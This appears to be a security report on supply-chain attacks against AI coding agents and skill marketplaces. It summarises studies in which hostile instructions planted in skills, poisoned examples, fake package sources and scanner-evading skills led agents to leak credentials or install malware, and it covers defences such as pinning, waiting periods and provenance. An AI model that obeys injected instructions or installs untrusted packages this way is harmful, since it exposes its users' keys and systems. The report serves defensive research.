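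A keyword search found possible references to credentials in 8,679 skills. The researchers then analysed the code and written instructions and kept 3,156 skills that might leak a credential. They ran each of these with Claude Code in an isolated container, using fake keys marked so that any leak could be traced. Each skill ran three times on its advertised task and three times with hostile instructions planted in the material it read. This left 1,427 skills with suspicious behaviour. Three researchers reviewed these by hand and decided that 907 were using credentials legitimately.

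The remaining 520 skills, 3.1% of the sample, leaked credentials. Chen and colleagues classified 437 of them as careless and 83, or 0.5% of the sample, as malicious. The careless skills leaked credentials in four ways, and some leaked them in more than one way.

| Kind of leak | Example | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Program output and logs | A leftover debugging line prints a login token | 352 |
| Published files | The developer's own API key is in the source code | 107 |
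| Insecure handling | A key appears in a command's arguments, where other programs can read it | 77 |
| Leftover files | A private key remains in a shared temporary folder | 5 |

Debugging output is a bigger problem for agents than for ordinary programs because the framework passes it to the model, and a prompt injection can later make the model repeat a token printed there. A thief still needs access to the conversation or its records, so a leak of this kind doesn't show that a token was stolen. The study found stronger evidence of theft in 68 skills (0.4% of the sample), which sent credentials to a server under an attacker's control.

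Chen and colleagues write that 89.6% of the 520 skills leaked credentials during normal execution, but by their own counts at most 54% leaked consistently in ordinary use. The other 237 skills leaked in at most one of the three ordinary runs and otherwise only when the researchers had planted hostile instructions.

They also blame AI coding assistants for spreading bad habits, because 72% of the skills with keys in their published files showed signs of AI-assisted development. They don't report the share among skills without such keys, and if it was also about 72%, the figure is no evidence that the assistants made a difference.

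Some of the study's limits suggest that 3.1% is probably too low. The code analysis handled only Python and JavaScript in detail and could lose track of a key copied to another variable. Each run ended after two minutes, so it would have missed malware that waited longer to act. The figure also depends on the reviewers' judgment of whether each use of a credential was legitimate. They agreed closely, but other reviewers might judge differently.

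After the researchers reported their findings, SkillsMP removed all 83 malicious skills, and developers fixed 91.6% of the cases with keys in published files. The same keys remained in more than 50 independent copies of the repositories. The researchers tested the skills with fake keys, so the study doesn't show how many of the real keys still worked. Copies also make malicious skills hard to count. After someone reported a malicious trading skill, a search for its name found four remaining copies, but the study traced its malicious code to 330 files in 70 repositories, under 15 skill names.

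Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study, *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* by Yi Liu and others, which confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380 registry entries. That is 0.16%, about a third of the rate on SkillsMP. All seven of its authors also worked on the SkillsMP study, so the two are not independent. The studies cover different skills and use different methods, so the higher rate on SkillsMP is not good evidence of a rise over time. Another study they cite found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of 31,132 skills, but it counted many weaknesses besides leaked credentials.

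### The missing denominators

The yearly risk to a typical agent is the number of agents that lose credentials in a year divided by the number in use. These counts give neither number. pepy.tech, which tracks Python downloads, recorded about 97 million downloads of LiteLLM in 30 days in the autumn of 2026, but this includes automated builds that fetch the same package repeatedly, so nobody can calculate the number of users from that total, let alone the number of agents.

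The skill studies report the share of skills that are malicious, but they count skills rather than installations, so a malicious skill with no users counts as much in the 0.5% as one with thousands. A user who picked 20 skills from SkillsMP at random would have about a 9% chance of getting at least one malicious skill. Real users don't pick at random. Their risk could be lower if they favour popular skills that many people have examined, or higher if they install whatever an attacker promotes most heavily.

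The figures also cannot show whether agents are at greater risk than other software. SOCRadar's published breakdown does not separate build jobs with an agent from those without one, and the poisoned Trivy could have stolen keys from a company that used no AI.

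## Tests of coding agents and skill marketplaces

Incident records rarely show whether an agent could have noticed a bad component before installing it. Researchers can test this by giving agents projects with known faults and repeating the trial many times. Other researchers have submitted bad skills and tool servers to marketplaces to see whether the marketplaces reject them.

### Faulty setup instructions

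When a developer asks a coding agent to set up a project, the agent reads the documentation and installs the packages it names. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) tested what agents do when the documentation leads them to a bad package. The attacker in these tests edits only a project's documentation or setup files, without breaking into a registry or the developer's computer.

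The researchers built twelve small Python projects with working code and put a different fault in each. Every agent received the same request to read the files, install the dependencies and check that the main module loaded. The request didn't mention security. Claude Code ran Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, and GitHub's Copilot command-line tool ran Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's Codex ran GPT-5.5, GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4-mini, and Cursor used its automatic model selection. These nine combinations of framework and model produced about 2,070 runs in June 2026.

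To catch a fault, an agent had to avoid or flag the bad package before installing it. The results in the table are totals across all nine combinations. A package source is a server the installer fetches packages from.

| Fault in the project | Runs that caught it | Combinations that caught it at least 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling of a package name | 268 of 270 | 9 |
| Misspelling in the dependency file | 270 of 270 | 9 |
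| Plausible variant of a name, such as a missing hyphen | 217 of 270 | 5 |
| Misspelling with a persuasive excuse | 234 of 270 | 6 |
| Two project files that disagree about a name | 90 of 90 | 9 |
| Hundreds of misspellings in one file | 44 of 90 | 3 |
| Private source that also offers a fake newer version of a public package | 55 of 90 | 5 |
| Untrusted source on the same computer | 17 of 90 | 1 |
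| Untrusted source on the internet | 30 of 90 | 3 |
| Untrusted source hidden in the dependency file | 25 of 90 | 1 |
| Build settings that redirect the installer to an untrusted source | 30 of 90 | 3 |
| Version with a known vulnerability | 0 of 270 | 0 |
| Error message that recommends an unrelated package | 90 of 90 | 9 |

The agents were much better at spotting bad package names than bad package sources. Bagmar and Saraf suspect this comes from the training data, since security advisories often mention misspelled packages, while company projects routinely tell developers to add a private package source. They did not test this explanation.

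Opus 4.8 in Claude Code caught the fault in all 200 of its runs that did not involve vulnerable versions. Before refusing the untrusted source on the same computer, it unpacked the package without installing it and read the malicious code inside. At least one model could therefore do the necessary analysis in June 2026, and newer models may do it more reliably.

Two of the low scores are less serious than they look. One fault was a package source on the developer's own computer, but developers often run one for legitimate reasons, as Bagmar and Saraf acknowledge when they leave this fault out of a later experiment. The other was a version with a known vulnerability, which isn't malware. An agent that installs it is doing what the project asked, although it should warn the user.

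None of the projects tested the kind of attack that hit LiteLLM, Nx and Microsoft's agent-framework, where a malicious release appeared under the correct name on the official registry. A perfect score would therefore not show that an agent would have refused those releases.

### The same model in two frameworks

Bagmar and Saraf also gave the same model the same project in different frameworks. Opus 4.8 caught the untrusted source on the same computer in all 10 Claude Code runs but in only 9 of 30 Copilot runs. Sonnet 4.6 did better in Copilot, catching the untrusted source on the internet in all 10 runs there and in none of the 10 Claude Code runs. A company therefore can't rely on tests of a model in one framework to predict how safely it will install packages in another.

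The researchers credit Claude Code's result to its practice of asking for approval before running a command, which gives the model a chance to act on anything suspicious. This explanation is doubtful because the runs were non-interactive, so nobody was there to give approval. They attribute Copilot's better result to security guidance in its system prompt, which is plausible, but they didn't repeat the test without the guidance. The frameworks clearly affected the results, but the experiment doesn't show which part of them was responsible.

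### Warnings after the installation

In the four tests that each planted a single wrong package name, agents tried to install the wrong package in 91 runs and warned about it afterwards in 68 of them. A malicious package could have run its code before the warning appeared. Warnings may also be less frequent in real attacks. Nobody had registered the wrong names in these tests, so the installations failed, and the errors gave agents a reason to look again. If an attacker had registered the name, the installation would have succeeded.

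Opus 4.8 installed vulnerable versions and then warned about them in 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code and 15 of 30 in Copilot. The other seven combinations of model and coding agent never gave a warning after installing. A late warning is more useful here because the developer can still upgrade before anyone exploits the vulnerability.

Some of these warnings depended on the installer. In a separate experiment, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each installed 20 vulnerable packages for Python, 20 for Rust and 20 for JavaScript. The Python and Rust installers printed no security notices, and neither model mentioned a vulnerability in those packages. The JavaScript installer, npm, printed a notice after each installation. Opus relayed all 20 notices, but GPT-5.5 relayed only one.

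### Prompts, reviews and a check before installation

Bagmar and Saraf next added security instructions to the prompt for the three Codex models. Without any instruction, the models missed the source hidden in the dependency file in all 15 runs. They caught it in 5 of 15 runs with a general reminder to be careful, 13 with an instruction to verify names and sources, and 14 with a detailed rule about untrusted sources. But the same models had caught it in 9 of 30 runs in the main experiment without any reminder, so the general reminder may not have helped.

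None of these instructions made the Codex models refuse a vulnerable version. Explicitly telling Sonnet 4.6 to check versions for known vulnerabilities raised its refusals of one vulnerable package from 2 of 10 runs to 10 of 10. Such prompts seem to help mainly against the danger they mention, so whoever writes them has to anticipate the attack.

Sonnet installed a malicious package in all 10 runs of this test. When the user then casually asked for a security review, it identified the package every time, but by then it was too late to protect the credentials.

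The researchers also wrote a program of about 400 lines that checks each Python installation command in Claude Code before it runs. It compares package names with those of popular packages, looks for untrusted sources and searches a vulnerability database. It caught 10 of the 11 faults they tested, missing only the misleading error message, which every model had caught without help. Its name and source checks wrongly flagged 5 of the 1,000 most downloaded Python packages.

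Bagmar and Saraf point out that those results come from faults the program was built to catch. The program would probably have let through the malicious LiteLLM releases, which had the right name, came from the official registry and had no published warning at first. It checks when a package first appeared, but not when the new version did. A waiting period for new versions would address that gap.

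### Test conditions and human developers

No one approved the agents' commands in any of the trials, so the results apply best to agents that run unattended. A developer who read each command might notice an unfamiliar address in it. Approval would help less with a source hidden in the dependency file, because the command shows only the file's name.

The projects were artificial, and most faults appeared in only one version. An agent that gave the same result ten times handled that project consistently, but it might respond differently to another package or address. The single-name and vulnerability tests are stronger because each used ten packages. The agents raised no false alarms on the few projects without faults, but the researchers tried too few to establish how often false alarms would occur in ordinary work. Repeating the trials might also give different results, because model providers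 can change a model without changing its name.

Bagmar and Saraf didn't give the same tasks to human developers. They argue that misspelled package names work well against people and badly against agents, but people might miss the untrusted sources as often as the agents did. They cite a 2016 thesis by Nikolai Tschacher that recorded 45,334 installations of misspelled packages in two weeks. This confirms that people make the mistake, but the thesis gives no rate to compare with the agents'.

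The closest comparison they cite is a study in which Tanmay Singla and others examined 117,062 dependency changes. Agents chose a version with a known vulnerability in 2.46% of cases and humans in 1.64%, but the two groups may have been working on different kinds of projects.

### Invented package names

Earlier research focused on the package names that language models invent when they write code. Spracklen and colleagues catalogued about 205,000 of them. An agent, however, can also read a project's files and search a registry before it installs anything.

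Bagmar and Saraf included a small test of whether agents invent package names. They gave agents a project that used Celery, a well-known Python package, but didn't name it in the documentation. All seven models worked out the correct name from the code in every run. The test covered only one package, which the models probably knew well, so it doesn't show that the problem has disappeared for obscure packages.

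### PromptMink

*Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes a real-world case. Pezo works for the security company ReversingLabs, which named the malware PromptMink and attributes it to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea. The attackers published bait packages on npm that contained no malicious code but depended on other packages that did. When npm removed one of the malicious packages in October 2025, the attackers published a replacement the same day and kept the bait packages.

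On 28 February 2026, a commit added one of the bait packages to openpaw-graveyard, an AI agent that trades cryptocurrency. The commit listed Claude Opus as a co-author. The malware came in as an inherited dependency and could steal the secrets that gave access to users' wallets.

The co-author line shows that Claude took part in the commit, but not whether Claude or the human developer chose the package. The other known case is better evidence that an agent chose the package, though it comes from the agent's own account. In January a bot called Zora wrote on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, that the same bait package had a function the bot needed to create a cryptocurrency.

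PromptMink shows that a coding agent can let a bad package through in practice, but it differs from the laboratory trials. Nobody had planted the package in the project's setup instructions. The project had not misspelled its name, it came from the official registry, and both it and the malicious dependency had been public for months. Checks like those in Bagmar and Saraf's program would probably have passed it. A malware database might have flagged it, because ReversingLabs, which sells access to such data, had been detecting malicious versions of the dependency since October.

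Pezo claims that the campaign fooled coding agents more successfully than humans. The attackers published more than 300 versions of 60 packages over seven months, and two known cases are too few to show how often either group fell for them. Agents' involvement is also easier to find, since a commit may name Claude and a bot may post about its work, while a human developer who installs the same package often leaves no public trace.

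### Skills with malicious examples

Attackers can also use skills to influence the code that an agent writes. Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, hid malicious code in skills' examples and configuration templates. An agent may copy this code into its own work and run it, even though the skill contains no explicit instruction to do anything harmful.

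Researchers used a language model to generate 1,070 adversarial skills from 81 starting examples and tested them in Claude Code, OpenHands, Codex and Gemini CLI. Depending on the framework and model, between 11.6% and 33.5% of the skills got past the agent's defences. Undisguised instructions to do the same harm never succeeded in the best-defended setup. Removing the framework's protections made one model run the malicious code 11.3 times as often but had almost no effect on another. This agrees with Bagmar and Saraf's finding that the framework and the model have to be tested together.

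Automated analysis of the skills' contents stopped 90.7% of the attacks, and 2.5% got past both the analysis and the model. These figures assume that the agent has already loaded the malicious skill, so they don't measure the risk of using a marketplace. They also average over all the generated skills, but a real attacker could test many and publish only the ones that work. After Qu and colleagues reported their findings, the makers of the tested frameworks confirmed four security issues and fixed two.

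### Submissions to marketplaces

OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports that nine of eleven registries of MCP tool servers accepted a malicious test server the company submitted. OX Security says only GitHub's managed registry blocked the submission, which leaves one registry unaccounted for. The test covered tool servers rather than skills, and it measured only whether registries accepted the server. An attacker would still have to persuade people to install it.

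Skill marketplaces scan the skills they publish. Between February and May 2026, ClawHub, a large marketplace, relied mainly on the malware service VirusTotal and a scanner called ClawScan, according to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team. On 1 June, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would help with the scanning too. In *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits reports that its researchers got malicious skills past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and the three scanners used by the marketplace skills.sh. The company says three of its four test skills took less than an hour to devise and build.

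The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security firm AIR promoted a fake skill, brand-landingpage, to real users. AIR presented it as a way to build web pages with Google's design tool Stitch. The firm got the skill into a popular collection on GitHub, which made it look well established, and advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers. The skill directed agents to follow setup instructions on a website that AIR controlled. At first the site led to Google's documentation. Once many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page's content with instructions to download and run a script.

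The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, which used these messages to count about 26,000 agents. Nobody has independently confirmed the number, and AIR had a commercial reason to report a large one because it was about to launch its own managed skill marketplace. The method is more credible than the count, because a scan before publication can't detect later changes to an outside page.

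Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), a scan result on skills.sh dated 23 April, rates a skill with the same name and outside link as safe. The scanner detected the link but described the website as the vendor's own and the download as standard setup. Comparing the address with Google's real one could have exposed the fake before AIR changed the page.

Using several scanners may help less than it seems. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* cites research in which seven scanners agreed on fewer than one in 500 of their combined flags. The article attributes this to each scanner examining a skill in isolation, without its outside links or later changes, but all seven share that weakness, so it can't explain why they disagree. They more likely apply different rules, so combining them would catch more bad skills but also produce more false alarms.

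### A formal guarantee for skills

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, tries to prove what a skill cannot do instead of searching for known signs of malware. In the paper's system, SkillFortify, a skill declares its level of access to each resource: none, read, write or administer. SkillFortify then analyses the skill using approximations meant to cover every way it could run. The paper's central theorem is that a skill reported as safe by this analysis cannot access anything beyond what it declared.

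The guarantee holds only within his mathematical model of skills. It also covers only which permissions a skill uses, not what it uses them for. A backup skill that declares access to files and the network could send those files to a thief without exceeding its declared permissions.

Under a second theorem, a skill cannot gain extra authority while it runs if its environment enforces the declared limits. Bhardwaj notes that OpenClaw, Anthropic's skills and MCP all lack a formal system of this kind. The theorem therefore doesn't protect a developer who runs a skill with the agent's full permissions.

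He tested the detector on 270 malicious and 270 benign skills. It scored 96.15% on F1, a measure that combines precision P (the share of flagged skills that are malicious) with recall R (the share of malicious skills that it flags):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The detector flagged no benign skills, so its precision was 1. Its recall must then have been about 0.926, which means it found 250 of the 270 malicious skills.

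SkillFortify combines pattern matching with a formal analysis of how information flows through a skill. Bhardwaj reports that the formal analysis found nothing that pattern matching had missed, so SkillFortify's score doesn't show that this analysis improved detection. The result also contradicts his introduction, which claims that the combination detects attacks invisible to pattern matching alone.

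The test produced no false alarms among 270 benign skills, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.1%, at the 95% confidence level. Even that rate could produce more false alarms than correct detections, because few skills on a real marketplace are malicious. If 0.5% of skills were malicious, as in the SkillsMP sample, a scan of 10,000 skills would correctly flag about 46 and could wrongly flag about 110.

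## Inventory, pinning and provenance

Marketplaces and agents both let bad components through, so a company needs its own controls on what enters an agent's environment. It can list the components, restrict which versions an installer accepts, delay installing new releases, and check who built each component. Each control would have stopped some of the attacks of 2025 and 2026 and missed others.

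### What a bill of materials records

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published the current official guidance, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, on 29 July 2026 with partner agencies from 13 other countries. For each component, it asks for the name, version, producer, licence, identifiers and place in the dependency tree. Unlike the 2021 edition, it also asks for a cryptographic hash of the file. The list should cover inherited dependencies, however deep, and the producer should issue a new list with each release.

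The guidance creates no legal duty, though the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. The guidance covers AI software but leaves any extra fields for AI to other documents. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary set of such fields in May. They describe an AI system's models, datasets and infrastructure, and the data that flows between its parts and to outside services.

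An agent needs a fuller record, because a compromised component does more or less damage depending on the tools and credentials around it.

| Part of the agent | What to record | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Packages | Exact version, hash and the environment that contains them | The agent may install more while it runs |
| Model | Provider, name and version | Operators cannot hash the weights of a closed model |
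| Tool servers | Source, version and tool descriptions | Code and descriptions can change between launches |
| Skills | Version, hash, declared permissions and dependencies | A skill can fetch outside pages or packages that change later |
| Credentials | Name, owner, scope, expiry and where to revoke them | Malicious code can request new ones |

Researchers have proposed formats for different parts of this record. Chu proposes adding models, system prompts and tool servers to the SBOM. For closed models, Chu suggests that the provider sign a statement linking the model's name to a fixed version of its service. Bhardwaj lists skills in an existing SBOM format so that companies can read the lists with tools they already have. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026), the most relevant of these proposals to stolen keys, leaves packages to the SBOM and records what the agent is permitted to do, including which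 tools, credentials, memory and data it can access. A reviewer who compares two versions of such a record can see that an agent has gained a token, even if none of its packages changed.

### Code that arrives after the list

A list made at build time describes the agent at that moment, but an agent that can run an installer may change its environment an hour later. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) cites measurements by the security company Bloom Security showing that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical work computer, not counting inherited dependencies. The article's figures for developers' machines are hard to reconcile, with nearly 350 packages a month in one place and two to three direct installations a day in another. Even at the lower figure, a month-old list could lack dozens of packages.

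In March, an SBOM of McMahon's project would have listed only the old, safe version of LiteLLM and missed the malicious one that Cursor had fetched onto his laptop for a tool server.

Skills have the same problem. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by SafeDep in which a skill's script named a dependency without a version, so the launcher fetched the newest release at each run. An attacker could wait until the skill had passed review and then publish a malicious release of the dependency, without touching the skill. The paper argues that nobody can detect this attack at review time because nothing malicious exists yet, but a reviewer can see that the version number is missing and reject the skill for that reason. Pinning would take the skill's author almost no effort, as the paper notes, but a malicious author can't be relied on to do it, so the marketplace or the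 operator has to require it.

*Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) proposes a separate record for each run, showing which skills were present and which the agent activated. This would help investigators work out what an agent did. For malware like LiteLLM's startup hook, which ran without the agent choosing anything, the operator also needs a current list of installed packages.

### Using the list during an attack

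When a malicious release is reported, defenders need to know which machines had it and which keys it could read. In October the attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials within hours, so a company that had to search every laptop by hand would probably have been too late. With an up-to-date list of installed packages stored off the machines, the security team could have found the affected ones without starting Python on them and running the malware again.

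An ordinary SBOM doesn't list keys. When over 230 secrets are in scope, as in LiteLLM's scanning job, a company that already has a list of them can start with the most dangerous ones instead of first finding out what they are. The list should contain names, owners and scopes but not the secrets themselves, since including them would make the list another target.

Build pipelines also need an inventory of the tools they run. An SBOM of LiteLLM would not normally have included Trivy, because the scanner ran during the build and did not ship with the product.

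A list helps only if someone acts on it, and LiteLLM failed to act on its list of keys to revoke in May.

### How accurate the lists are

CISA wants a company to be able to rule out a vulnerability if the SBOM doesn't list the vulnerable component, but current tools are often too inaccurate for that.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) tested two SBOM generators, Syft and Trivy. Syft covered 43.78% of JavaScript dependencies and Trivy 32.71%, while on Rust projects they reached 100% and 83.85%. If the malicious package were a random JavaScript dependency, Trivy's list would omit it about two times in three. Some of the differences between the tools come from reasonable but incompatible decisions about what to include rather than from bugs, but any omission can still hide a malicious package from a defender.

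*A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) found that the tools it evaluated detected fewer than 58.5% of dependencies in a set of real projects. It attributes this partly to the projects, which often don't state their dependencies clearly. Some tools try to fill the gaps by installing the software, which is risky if the software contains malware.

A longer component list can be less accurate. In *Beyond Compliance* (2026), GitHub's tool listed more components for Python and Java than Microsoft's, but Microsoft's was more accurate when the researchers checked both against lists they had made by hand. Attackers can also write a project's dependency files so that some tools misread them, according to *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a literature review.

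An SBOM is better for confirming that a company has a compromised package than for ruling it out. For a particular environment, a lock file or the installer's record is usually a safer source because it shows what the installer selected.

### Tags, versions and hashes

Pinning restricts what an installer accepts, but how much it protects depends on what the pin refers to.

| Pin | What an attacker can still change | What happened in the incidents |
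|---|---|---|
| Movable tag | The code that the tag points to | Attackers redirected 76 of 77 trivy-action tags; "latest" for LiteLLM's Docker image moved to malware in October |
| Exact version | Sometimes the files offered under that version | Fixed versions protected users of LiteLLM's official Docker image in March |
| Content hash | Nothing, unless the pinned code fetches something else | Most workflows that pinned trivy-action to a commit hash escaped |

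After the attack on Trivy's tags, Aqua Security called pinning to a full commit hash the only reliable protection. It also warned users not to trust GitHub's "Immutable" badge by itself, because the attackers may have moved Trivy's tags and then used the feature to lock them.

A hash protects only the code it covers, so some workflows with a clean, pinned trivy-action still fetched the poisoned setup-trivy. Developers have to pin the whole chain, including anything a pinned script downloads.

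Until July 2026, a project could also add files to a PyPI release years after publishing it. A release can consist of several files, for example one for each type of computer. An attacker with a stolen publishing token could have added a malicious file to an old version that thousands of projects had pinned. Pinning hashes would normally have protected against this, but pinning only the version number might not have.

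PyPI closed this gap by rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old, as *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) explains. It merged the change on 8 July and knows of no attacker who had used the weakness. The staff first discussed a limit in January 2024, but some projects relied on adding files to old releases to support new versions of Python. They returned to the idea in March 2026, after the attacks on LiteLLM and Telnyx. In the discussion that led to the rule, *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?*, a search of PyPI's database found that 1,295 projects had added a file to a release at least 14 days old since the start of 2025. Only 56 of the 15,000 most popular packages had done so to support Python 3.14.

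PyPI says it already rejects the files, although SecurityWeek reported that PyPI would enforce the limit later. Installers still have no standard way to check that a release is closed, so PyPI advises users not to rely on the limit yet. The limit does not affect new malicious versions, which attackers published in every PyPI incident described here.

Pins also have to change eventually, or the software keeps its old vulnerabilities. Many projects leave this to Dependabot, a GitHub bot that proposes updates as pull requests. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et al., 2026) cites earlier research in which 56.2% of the update schedules in Dependabot's configuration files were daily. Other automated tools merged about 8% of Dependabot's pull requests. A project that updates its pins every day and merges the changes automatically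 is not much safer than one without pins.

### A day's wait

A waiting period, or cooldown, makes an installer or update bot ignore a version until it has been public for a set time. If the registry removes a malicious version before the waiting period ends, nobody who follows the rule installs it.

| Malicious code | Time available | Would a 24-hour wait have excluded it? |
|---|---|---|
| agent-framework 1.26.2 | 8 to 22 minutes, depending on the account | Yes |
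| agent-framework 1.26.1 | About 31 minutes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, March | 40 minutes according to LiteLLM; 2 hours 32 minutes according to PyPI | Yes |
| LiteLLM, October, on PyPI | 1 hour 44 minutes (104 minutes) | Yes |
| Trivy 0.69.4 | About 3 hours 20 minutes | Yes |
| Nx | 5 hours 20 minutes | Yes |
| Cline | About 8 hours | Yes |
| Trivy Docker images | About 10 hours | Yes |
| Redirected trivy-action tags | About 12 hours | No, most of the versions were old |
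| PromptMink's malicious dependency | Months | No |

A 24-hour wait before installing new releases would have excluded every one that a registry removed within a day, and even 12 hours would have been enough. The 24-hour wait might also have broken the chain from Trivy to LiteLLM. If LiteLLM had applied this wait to every copy of Trivy it ran, version 0.69.4 would have disappeared before anyone there could install it.

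Waiting periods began as protection against broken builds. According to Tanaka and colleagues, the update bot Renovate introduced one in 2019 because npm lets publishers withdraw a package within 72 hours. Dependabot added the option in July 2025 as a security feature. By the end of April 2026, 135 of the 1,462 popular repositories in their study (9%) had used it, and none had dropped it completely. The most common general delay was seven days. GitHub has since made three days the default. The incidents in the table support its argument, quoted in Slashdot's *New GitHub, PyPI Policies Hope to Boost Supply Chain Security*, that this "pushes you past the window where most of these attacks live".

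Dependabot's delay on new releases applies only to updates it proposes, so an agent that runs an installer directly can still get a release that is six minutes old, as Cursor did. Several installers, including npm and uv, now have their own waiting periods, but an agent with command-line access may be able to change those settings.

An approved mirror is a company server that stores copies of permitted packages and can hold back new versions for everyone. It is harder to bypass, but only if the network blocks the agent's direct access to public registries. Someone also has to delete bad versions from the mirror, because a registry's quarantine does not remove the mirror's copies.

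### Where waiting fails

A waiting period did not help with trivy-action because its tags already existed, and an installer's age check would have measured them as months or years old. Pinning to a hash covers this case, so the two controls work best together.

Waiting also fails if the malware stays available for longer than the delay, as PromptMink's did. Waiting blocks a working tool that turns malicious, like codexui-android, only if someone detects the altered version during the delay. Most of the incidents in the table are there because someone discovered them within hours, so the table makes waiting look more effective than it is. It shows that a short delay works well against attacks that people discover quickly, but it doesn't show that a delay would stop most attacks.

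The main drawback of delaying updates is that it also delays urgent security fixes. A company that waits a week to install every update leaves known vulnerabilities open for that week, and attackers may already be exploiting them. Dependabot's default delay therefore does not apply to security updates. This exemption is sensible, but someone should review an urgent fix before installing it, because an attacker with a stolen token can label a malicious release a security fix.

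Security companies can still discover malware while their customers wait to install new releases, because they scan packages as soon as they appear. In October, a researcher at Upwind reported the LiteLLM malware after 27 minutes. Some people object that nobody would discover malware if everyone waited, and the March incident partly supports them. McMahon noticed that malware because it crashed his laptop, so its discovery might have taken longer if he and everyone else had waited.

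Some users will always install new releases at once, but it would be better not to depend on them to discover malware. Registries and security companies can run new releases in isolated containers with fake keys, as Chen and colleagues did with skills. Attackers may respond by writing malware that stays inactive for a week. A scanner that reads the code could still find it, but a user watching for strange behavior would not.

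### What provenance proves

Provenance is evidence of where a package came from, such as a digital signature or an attestation. Neither proves that the code is safe. A signature ties a file to whoever can use the signing key. An attestation is a signed statement about how a build service made the file, including the source repository and the workflow.

Trusted publishing controls who can upload a release. On npm, a project registers in advance which repository and workflow may publish its package (Datadog Security Labs, *decoding the recommendations for npm maintainers*).

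These controls are most useful against direct uploads with stolen credentials, as happened to LiteLLM in March, to Cline and probably to agent-framework. An installer that required an attestation from each project's usual workflow would have rejected these releases if the project normally published attestations. Trusted publishing would also have helped, but only if the projects had revoked their old tokens.

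### Valid provenance for malicious packages

If attackers control the pipeline, it signs their code like any other. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious package files under the name of TanStack, a maker of JavaScript libraries. SLSA (2026), a project that defines security levels for build systems, explains how they did it. The attackers opened a pull request that ran code in TanStack's repository and placed altered files in a shared cache, much as Khan had shown was possible at Cline. The release job loaded those files, and the attackers then took the job's identity token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish the packages.

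The attestations named the right repository, workflow and branch. They were accurate, because the code really had run there.

The SLSA project disputes several reports that these packages met its Build Level 3. It has an interest in defending its standard, but its argument is sound. Level 3 requires the build platform to prevent one build from altering another's cache and to keep signing keys away from the build's own code. The attackers who compromised TanStack did what these rules are meant to prevent. According to the project, npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, which does not require this isolation.

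Better isolation would not have prevented every pipeline compromise. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* describes an attack on Red Hat on 1 June, in which someone used a maintainer's account to add a fake release workflow to throwaway branches. The workflow published more than 30 npm packages that contained a credential-stealing worm. The attacker had given it the same file name as the real workflow, and npm accepted the packages because its default settings check the repository and the workflow's file name but not the branch, as Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* explains.

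| Attack | What the build evidence showed | Check that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| TanStack, May 2026 | The right repository, workflow and branch | An alert when a failed job publishes a package |
| Red Hat, June 2026 | The right repository and file name, but a throwaway branch | A rule that accepts releases only from approved branches |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | A source repository with an extra hyphen in its name | A comparison with the correct name |

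The checks on the branch and repository name could have blocked the releases. The alert would have come after TanStack's packages were public, but SLSA estimates it could have shortened the attack by hours.

Independent rebuilding is a stronger test. Someone outside the project rebuilds the package from the public source code and compares the result with the published package. For LiteLLM in October, this would have revealed three extra files, and GMO Flatt Security found the malware in essentially this way. The comparison works well only if two untampered builds produce the same result, and it cannot detect malicious code already in the public source. Rebuilding also takes time, which a waiting period can provide.

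### The npm flaw disclosed in October 2026

Trusted publishing also depends on how the registry recognizes a repository. Bloom Security found that npm relied on the repository's name instead of its permanent ID, a flaw it called SlugFest. Adebayo reports that more than 1,500 packages were vulnerable, with over 10 million downloads in total, but these figures don't measure how many packages were altered. GitHub, which owns npm, released a fix on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom reported the flaw.

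Names are weak identifiers because they can change hands. If an organization gives up its GitHub name, someone else may be able to register it. BoostSecurity's *Sleeper Squats* explains that the new owner could then obtain identity tokens that looked the same as the old owner's. A registry that checked only the name would accept them, so the attacker would not need to steal a credential.

Tal Skverer had already disclosed the problem of recycled names in February 2025, and in 2026 GitHub began adding permanent ID numbers to its identity tokens. The first version joined the name and the number with a hyphen. But organization names can contain hyphens, so an attacker could have registered a name that matched another organization's new identity. GitHub turned the feature off about an hour after a researcher reported this, according to BoostSecurity, and later re-released it with an @ sign instead.

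## Revoking, rotating and expiring credentials

Pinning, waiting periods and provenance checks keep many malicious releases out, but attackers got past each of them in 2026. Once malware has copied a key, the owner can still disable it before the thief does much with it.

### Exposure time

The exposure time of a stolen credential runs from the theft to its expiry or its revocation, whichever comes first:

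E = min(t_expiry, t_revocation) − t_theft

A credential without an expiry date has an infinite t_expiry, so only revocation can end its exposure. In the table, the thief is assumed to steal the one-hour token and the 90-day key halfway through their lifetimes.

| Credential | Nobody revokes it | The owner revokes it after 24 hours | The owner revokes it after 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
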